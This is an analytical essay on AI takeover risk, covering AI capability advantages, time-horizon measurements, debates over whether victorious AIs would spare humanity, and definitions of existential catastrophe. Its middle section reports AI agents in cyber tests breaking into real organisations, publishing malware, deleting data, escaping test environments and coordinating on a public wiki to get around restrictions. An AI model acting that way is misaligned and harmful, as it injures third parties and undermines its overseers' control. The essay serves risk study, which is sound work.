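Software is easy to copy, so one capable system could soon become a very large workforce, but each copy needs a computer to run on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many AI chips it has. A hostile AI would likewise be limited by the number of chips it could use.

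**Speed.** Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, puts the ratio at about ten million. This compares components, so it doesn't mean that an AI thinks ten million times faster than a person. AI systems also don't tire, and their hardware can be far larger than a brain, enough to fill a warehouse.

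**Money.** An AI could earn money by trading or by selling its work, then use it to buy computing power or pay people for physical labour. Money would help most at the beginning, when the AI would still depend on people for nearly everything.

**Cyber skill.** Most systems that keep a modern country running depend on software, which has flaws. In one competition reported by Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real programs. Defenders can use the same skill to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

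**Persuasion.** Experiments show that AI-written material can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written material. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that people were already using AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. Talking a general into surrendering an army would also take far more persuasive skill than matching a human writer does.

AIs might not need to seize power if people had already handed it to them. Bales and colleagues suggest that armed forces might give AI control of drones because it flies them better. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have since given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, especially one losing ground to a rival.

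Delegated control differs from the other advantages because people can decline to grant it. Bengio and colleagues identify three relevant features of an AI's deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach from there, and what it has permission to do. A mediocre system that runs a data centre has more opportunities to take power than a brilliant one that answers customers' questions about parcels.

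### One seizure or many?

Bostrom calls a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition in the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. Writers on security mostly apply the idea to states. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state that could subdue its rivals and cancel their nuclear deterrents would have a "strategic monopoly" on power, which they distinguish from being able to subdue rivals but not cancel their deterrents. Rendall and colleagues add that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might end up at the top of the hierarchy instead of the state that built it.

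Such a lead may be very hard to get. AI might in theory help one side find its enemy's submarines or shoot down every missile. But the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat these approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rivals might also act before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to produce a monopoly or lose control of its AI. Sabotage would work only if states noticed the danger in time, and an AI hiding its abilities would give them less warning than a government building a new class of missile.

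A single system would need a decisive strategic advantage to seize the whole world, because it would have to beat every army, every government and every other AI. Many systems acting together would not each need that advantage. In his fifth premise, Carlsmith counts the power that AI systems gain "in aggregate", and he puts less emphasis than other writers do on one actor coming to dominate. If a thousand systems each took over one company, utility or military unit, people could lose power without any one system dominating the rest.

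A single AI system trying to take power has to move fast or stay hidden, since it is outnumbered until it wins. A large group of systems has to cooperate, and its members may have different goals or gain more by helping people. Copies of one model are the most likely to cooperate because they would probably share the same flaws. So the number of AI systems matters less than whether they would side with one another, which researchers can test.

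In the last of the four survival stories, some powerful AIs have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is found by multiplying their chances of failure, just as Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises. If each story had an even chance of coming true when the others had failed, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, and they cover only destruction, so the risk of a takeover could be higher.

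### How capable are systems in late 2026?

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do by themselves is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that horizons on software tasks had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

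These numbers are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The older test had few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR has since added longer tasks, but the problem remains because paying experts to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive.

The tasks are also mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Taking power from governments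 would depend heavily on this kind of judgement. An AI attempting it would have no automatic check on whether its plan was working, and few chances to try again.

Performance at work is weaker still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of what an AI can do in an ordinary office, let alone against people trying to stop it.

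Faster AI research could close these gaps. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this as a reason to move their forecasts earlier. They now think it likely that in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The evidence behind that forecast is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

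Time horizons are relevant to the first step of the argument because they show that people are building systems that can carry out increasingly long plans. They do not measure what the systems would do with that ability if left alone.

### What have AI agents done outside their limits?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

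Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model published malicious software in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into third parties' accounts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

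This is strong evidence of ability. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work with no human guidance, and the victims were real organisations rather than practice targets. But the tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on one such product would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, though one experimental kind of monitoring would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

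The evidence on motive is more mixed. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation. The company then re-ran the model from various points in the incident with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped after it concluded that its target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and treated it as part of the exercise, though it attacked less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*,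 reports that a fault in the test kept it running until its computing allowance ran out.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal anything. These findings should be treated with caution because the company was judging its own products, but it has brought in METR to investigate independently, and its own September assessment was harsher than its first.

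The incidents support the claim that power helps with most goals. Passwords and access to other people's machines are a modest kind of power, and the models acquired them because they were useful for a task unrelated to gaining control over people. But the models sought this power for a single exercise, and there is no sign that they were trying to keep it. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires unintended power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage, far more than these incidents caused.

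Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the improvement, because the newer models acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Not every incident was due to a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions.

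On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that they had also hacked another company. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This is further evidence that test environments don't reliably contain the strongest systems. It is more direct evidence about the models' abilities than about their motives, since a model might escape a test only to finish it.

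In September OpenAI confirmed another, stranger case that bears on whether many systems might act together. A group of agents doing web research had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. The Nightingale Collective, which investigated, counted about 18,000 posts, in which the agents shared answers, compared notes on their environment and helped one another get around restrictions. Anthropic's four models had each worked alone, so its finding of no coordination shows little about how groups of agents behave. The wiki case shows that agents can start cooperating through a public channel. They were cooperating on assigned research, and nothing in Muncaster's account suggests that they were after lasting power. But the posts accumulated on an open website until independent researchers worked out what was happening, which is a poor sign for any plan that depends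 on catching such cooperation early.

### Do systems still lack the capabilities?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems could not cause loss of control. They reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but failed at longer ones, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They concluded that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible.

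That part of the judgement is out of date. The Claude models worked for more than a day in some cases and found ways past obstacles nobody had planned for, in systems they had never seen. METR's estimated time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which suggests rapid growth. These estimates require success only half the time, so they can't be compared directly with half an hour of reliable work.

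The broader judgement has held up better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that an AI would need to combine many abilities over long periods in the real world, including continuing to operate while people tried to shut it down. Existing models couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers. None of Anthropic's four models held out against a human attempt to stop it, and the company examined the runs, notified the victims and changed its tests. After these incidents, people still had a clear and fairly short path to regaining control.

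However, human oversight was slow to detect the Opus 4.6 break-in, which happened in January 2026, a month before Bengio and colleagues published their assessment. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the break-in, and the company found it only in August.

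## Would people survive a takeover?

Nobody has seen how AIs would treat people they had defeated. Surveys of AI researchers don't settle this, because their questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A few researchers debate what victorious AIs would want and what they would give up by leaving people alive.

AIs might kill people to win or keep power, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or because they wanted people dead. The side effect that matters most in this debate is from industrial expansion, in which AIs build so many factories and power stations that the planet becomes too hot for people. A slight concern for human life might stop an AI from overheating the planet, but it would be much less likely to stop an AI fighting for its own survival from killing people.

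### Greenblatt's estimate

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 per cent of people now alive will die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is an average over possible outcomes, so it would be the same if half of humanity were certain to die or if there were an even chance of everyone or nobody dying. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he breaks his estimate down in enough detail for others to check it.

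He defines death broadly, to include changing people without their informed consent so drastically that they would think it as bad as dying, such as by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it causes the death of every human being within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people in expectation |
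| An active wish to kill people or transform them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation |

The last row applies only to the 85 per cent of cases in which expansion doesn't kill everyone, so the total chance of extinction is 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 23 per cent. Greenblatt rounds this to 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

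He doesn't show how he reaches 35 per cent, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. They imply that, in cases without extinction, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people and the takeover itself about 21 per cent. If the two are independent, about 66 per cent of people survive both (0.84 × 0.79), so about 34 per cent die, and active hostility kills a few more.

The figures for expansion rest on further guesses. Greenblatt assumes that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to spare people. He first puts the chance that this motive would be too weak at 20 per cent, then lowers it to 15 per cent because some AIs might care much more. Multiplying the 85 per cent chance that the motive exists by the 85 per cent chance that it is strong enough gives a 72 per cent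 chance that people are spared. He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends almost entirely on his first figure, the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little. One reader accepted the outline of the argument but put that chance at only 10 to 15 per cent. If the rest of Greenblatt's estimates stay the same, that lower figure implies a roughly 90 per cent chance that expansion would kill most people.

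Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion under his post, he raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, to perhaps 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. His earlier estimate was 15 per cent for expansion alone, but he didn't specify whether the new one had the same scope. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

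### What it would cost to spare people

AIs that wanted as many resources as possible would eventually spread to other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the longer they waited, the fewer galaxies they could ever reach. Greenblatt thinks this delay would be the main drawback of sparing people for the AIs, since they might have to pause while they moved everyone into shelters. He expects a delay of probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so he estimates the AIs would lose well under one billionth of the resources they would eventually control.

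Some ways of keeping people alive would take more of an AI's resources than others. Greenblatt thinks that leaving the Earth's environment intact would delay an AI longer than building shelters would, but probably by less than a year, and would use something like a billionth of its resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use a trillionth. So an AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep humanity in shelters or on a computer. Once the AIs had spread through space, giving people an entire star would take almost none of their resources.

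Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, accepts that AIs could spare people at little loss to themselves. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines AIs enclosing the Sun in solar collectors. If they left a gap for light to reach the Earth, they would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would lose the same share of a $170 billion fortune by giving away $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send $77 to any particular stranger, because he would also have to want to.

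Even AIs that did want to spare people might not do so. Greenblatt gives three reasons:

- **Impatience.** If an AI cared mainly about the near future, a month's delay could seem very expensive. Such an AI would also have less to gain from a takeover, and more reason to accept a deal with people instead.
- **Competition.** If several AIs were racing for resources and couldn't agree to slow down, any one that paused to protect people might lose a large share to its rivals.
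- **Neglect.** An AI might never get round to such a minor goal. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano regards competition as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that expanding a few days sooner would gain AIs as a group almost nothing, but might decide a war between them. This is a reason to doubt that people would be safer under many AIs than under one, since rivals might not be able to wait a month as a single ruler could.

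### Would an AI pay even a small price?

Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it left them alone but enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch people closely enough to stop them from doing this.

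Christiano objects that Soares doesn't quantify any of this. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, so even a tiny preference about whether they lived would outweigh the gain. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources on security. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife or honouring gods they don't believe in.

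Soares replied that his essay was about an AI that didn't care about people at all and wasn't meant to show that AIs would be like that, though he believes they would be. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, and he doesn't think researchers are on course to do either. Christiano thinks AIs' preferences will probably be messy, like people's, with many minor concerns mixed in. He finds it hard to be confident that none of those concerns would favour the civilisation that built the AIs.

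The two sides also have different ideas of what caring a little means. Suppose that sparing people costs a fraction *f* of an AI's total resources *R*. One kind of AI sets aside a fixed share *s* of whatever it owns for people's survival. People live if

*s* > *f*

which is an easy condition to meet when *f* is a billionth. Another kind of AI compares every use of its resources with the best alternative. If it values human survival at *w* and each unit of resources at *v*, people live only if

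*w* > *v* × *f* × *R*

In this second case, the small fraction is not reassuring, because *R* is enormous, and even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy.

A reader of Greenblatt's post raised this objection with the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he was predicting AIs that would set aside a share, as people often do. He argued that even people who want to do as much good as possible overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. Estimates of survival depend heavily on which kind of preference a very powerful AI would acquire in training, and nobody yet knows which it would be.

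So far, people are the only minds as capable as these AIs would have to be, and they care somewhat about weaker creatures. In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources helping weak creatures get what they want. He thought it would be strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. AI developers also train their systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, whereas human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it. One example is weak evidence, but it should make anyone hesitate to put the chance of a slightly kind AI near zero.

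Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most ways an AI could care about people would turn out badly for those people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI with a conservationist who loves nature but would gladly remove the parasites. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to alter it first. Or it might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, and humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. Yudkowsky and Soares call caring in the right way a "narrow target". They also warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because its good behaviour may have many causes that would not last once it had far more power.

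Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound more difficult than it is. When people try to help someone who turns out to hate the idea, they usually try something else. An AI would not need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people didn't want it to kill or rewire them. Soares said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. Under Greenblatt's definition, severe enough warping would still count as death.

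In their book's companion, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save them. Their argument that partial kindness could go wrong is persuasive, but it supports their confidence in extinction less well, because many of their examples leave people alive in conditions they would hate.

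### Could people make it worth an AI's while?

An AI might spare people it found useful, as Bales allows, and one way people could be useful is by trading with it. In economics, the law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky answers that the law compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land and sunlight. Similarly, horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

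*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that misalignment and an enormous gap in strength do not by themselves guarantee catastrophe. It considers four cases, each worse for people than the one before. In the first, people can credibly punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. People have something to bargain with in most of these cases.

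People's bargaining power could fade after a takeover. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that sometimes fail and need people to restore them. If people choose to restore the AIs that treat them well, AIs have an incentive to treat people well. That incentive weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves or become so numerous that people can help only a few. AIs that depended entirely on people could not outlast them, but self-sufficient AIs might keep multiplying as the human population shrank. In the winter lockout, the AIs might need human repair crews in the first year but not by the thirtieth.

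Greenblatt puts more hope in others rewarding AIs for sparing people than in the value of human labour. He thinks AIs might one day meet aliens who would reward them for having kept humanity alive. He also takes seriously *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that had kept control of its AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had just taken over, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that really had taken over couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it would have some reason to spare people.

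Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of his hope to trade of these kinds and 40 per cent to AIs' own preferences. Soares thinks the reasoning behind acausal trade is confused, though he concedes that an AI might plausibly store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens. Another reader pointed out that some buyers might prefer a frozen specimen to a living society. Trade is the most speculative part of Greenblatt's case, and without it his 85 per cent would be hard to defend. He later put the chance that AIs would care enough on their own at about 35 per cent.

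### Killing to win

None of this would help much during the struggle for power. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody, depending largely on how strong the AIs were. A vastly superior AI might win without violence. One that was only slightly stronger than humans could still be threatened by missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and might be safer with most people dead. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from starting a pandemic.

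Human coups are a reason to expect fewer deaths, because they usually kill only a small share of a country's people. The plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed, which might provoke resistance. Some readers objected that a general needs people to rule, whereas an AI with robots might not. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need few of their citizens, yet coups in their countries needn't involve mass killing. A reader answered that such rulers still have to sell the minerals abroad and could face sanctions for a massacre. The coup comparison therefore works best for AIs that still depend on human workers or allies, and is weak evidence about AIs that depend on nobody.

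Another reader suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war, by hacking or by faking launch orders, and then rebuild with whatever robots were left. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly, and less than a quarter of humanity in total. This fits the RAND team's conclusion that nuclear weapons alone would probably not cause extinction. Such a war would still be the worst disaster in history, and an AI might cause one even if its takeover failed.

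Greenblatt sees a smaller, but not zero, chance that an AI would kill people simply because it wanted to. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strong preferences about them. It might, for example, want everyone to approve of it, and alter their brains so that they did. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them. Greenblatt thinks strong preferences about the people alive today are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones.

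### Few deaths or nearly all?

Levin, another participant in the debate, agrees with parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects the outcomes to cluster at two extremes. His overall forecast for superintelligence, which includes futures without a takeover, has three parts:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people killed | 8% |
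| Fewer than 1% of people killed | 63% |

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if industrial expansion were about to kill them, for example by boiling the oceans. Either they would stop the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions of people and lets the rest live.

He adds that societies tend to withstand damage until their defences fail, and then suffer much greater losses. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army may protect civilians from a massacre until it is defeated. He also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill some passengers and spare others.

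Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation. He doesn't give the steps, but treating the first two rows of the table as the takeovers, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second, gives the same figure, (29 + 4) ÷ 37. On this reading, every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people, so the lockout could not happen. If some of the 63 per cent were bloodless takeovers, the expected share of deaths would be lower.

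Levin's argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions through expansion alone while everyone else did nothing. The argument is weaker when people can't resist, because an AI that already controlled the drones and the power stations might have nothing to fear from the survivors and no need to exterminate them. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as coolly as Greenblatt supposes, which makes arguments about billionths of a galaxy less reassuring.

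Christiano published his estimates in 2023, before any of the systems described in the previous section existed. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of one, within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The second figure is half the first, which suggests that about half of takeovers would kill most people. He warned that his answers changed from day to day, and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another.

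All these numbers are judgements, with no record of past takeovers to test them against, and the people who made them have changed their minds. In a comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone. Together these implied a 33 per cent chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later edited the comment and lowered the first figure to 20 per cent. The estimates are mainly useful for showing which assumptions would have to change to reach a different answer.

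### Surviving the centuries afterwards

People might live through a takeover and still die out under the AIs that had won. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe both dangers with one formula. Let *m*(*t*) be the hazard at time *t* after the takeover, meaning the rate at which extinction threatens a humanity that has survived until then. The chance that humanity is still alive at time *t* is

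M(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

The integral adds up all the hazard so far, and the exponential turns the total into a chance of survival. If the hazard stays constant at *m* a year, the formula simplifies to M(*t*) = e^(−*mt*), and humanity would last 1/*m* years on average. At 1 per cent a year, the average is 100 years, but the chance of surviving a full century is only 37 per cent.

Applying the formula to Greenblatt's estimate shows how much timing matters. He puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at 25 per cent. All of that risk could fall at the moment of takeover, or it could be spread over that period as a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year. The table compares the chances of survival in these two cases with those under a hazard of 1 per cent a year.

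| Pattern of risk | After 1 year | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of immediate extinction, then no danger | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1% a year | 99.9% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% a year | 99% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |

After 300 years, the first two patterns look almost the same, but living through them would be very different. In the second, almost everyone alive at the takeover could die of old age, and their distant descendants would face the danger instead.

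Growiec and Prettner describe several ways extinction might come late. An AI might look after people in most respects but place no value on something they need, such as fresh water or breathable air. People would be safe until the AI found a way to do without it, and then they would die. Pollution or other side effects of rapid growth might build up until they became deadly, while the AI refused to revise its goals. Or the AI might stop working, leaving people with machines they could neither run nor repair.

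The paper's model assumes that nobody would survive a takeover by an AI that doesn't care about people at all. This leaves out the possibility that such an AI would keep people alive because it needed their labour or expected someone to pay for them.

A constant annual hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls quickly enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. For example, if the hazard began at 1 per cent a year and halved every 50 years, the sum would never exceed about 0.72, and humanity would have a 49 per cent chance of never dying out. Turchin and Denkenberger's view that the danger peaks before AIs achieve global power fits a falling hazard of this kind. But the hazard might rise if the AIs kept people alive at first only because they needed them.

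## Would a takeover that left people alive still be a catastrophe?

A takeover could still be an existential catastrophe under the two best-known definitions, even if the danger of extinction then faded and people lived under AI rule for as long as the Earth could support them.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently destroy most of its "potential for desirable future development". Even without going extinct, humanity might stagnate and never develop the most advanced technology open to it, develop that technology in a dismal and irreparable way, which he calls flawed realisation, or develop it with good prospects and later ruin them. A bloodless takeover could be a flawed realisation if the AIs built a hugely powerful civilisation and did nothing worthwhile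 with it.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible state. *Existential risks*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, similarly puts life imprisonment in the same category as death for an individual, because a prisoner may stay healthy but has lost most of the life they hoped for.

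Permanent disempowerment meets these definitions only if the future under AI rule would be much worse than the one people could otherwise have had, because neither definition requires humans to stay in charge. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AIs. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord explaining that he doesn't mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens* either.

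### Why permanence matters

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the deaths of the first 99 per cent are the bigger loss. Parfit thought killing the last 1 per cent would be far worse, because it would also end human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years. By the same reasoning, a bloodless but permanent takeover might be a greater loss than a war that killed billions but let the survivors rebuild. An AI regime that people overthrew after ten years could be terrible, but most of humanity's future would still lie ahead.

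People living under such a regime could not be sure whether it was permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) illustrates this problem with a totalitarian government that takes over the world with the help of AI. If an existential catastrophe is an event that *actually* destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be certain that one has happened as long as the government might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by likelihood.

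Suppose that after the winter lockout, people have a 10 per cent chance of regaining power and a future as good as the one they lost, and that the future is worthless if they fail. The lockout has then cut the future's expected value by 90 per cent. That could make it an existential catastrophe from the first day under a definition based on expected value, even if people later recovered. If they did recover, it would not count as one under a definition that requires permanent loss.

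Carlsmith sees difficulties with both approaches. After a takeover, a wonderful future would still be possible in the sense that the AIs could choose to create it, just as a person could jump out of a window but won't. His own loose definition therefore considers only how civilisation could *realistically* develop. Expected value has the opposite problem, because it can fall just because people learn bad news. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might drop sharply, even though nothing had happened to humanity.

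### Carlsmith's defence of his final premise

Carlsmith gives a 95 per cent chance that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He defends this premise only briefly and admits that he hasn't thought about it much. The main reason to doubt the premise is that the AIs might create a good future themselves.

One version of this hope is that all sufficiently intelligent minds would discover what is right and want to do it. Carlsmith rejects this using the example of an AI whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good". He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents would converge on cooperation because cooperation benefits them, but he thinks it would be unwise to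 rely on this once AIs were much stronger than people.

AIs might also create value without sharing human morality. They might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or training might have given them some human values along with the wrong ones. Greaves likewise argues that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AIs replace humans, provided the AIs are intelligent and sentient. Even AIs that felt nothing could create a good future by bringing many happy beings into existence.

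Carlsmith mentions several of these possibilities but doesn't investigate them, so his 95 per cent is more of a first impression than a finding. Lowering it to 50 per cent would only reduce his original estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 5 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

Carlsmith puts more emphasis on the word "unintended". Sophisticated AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and may have fair claims to political rights. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule them, and he accepts that sharing power with AIs may eventually be the right choice. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, once they understand what is at stake.

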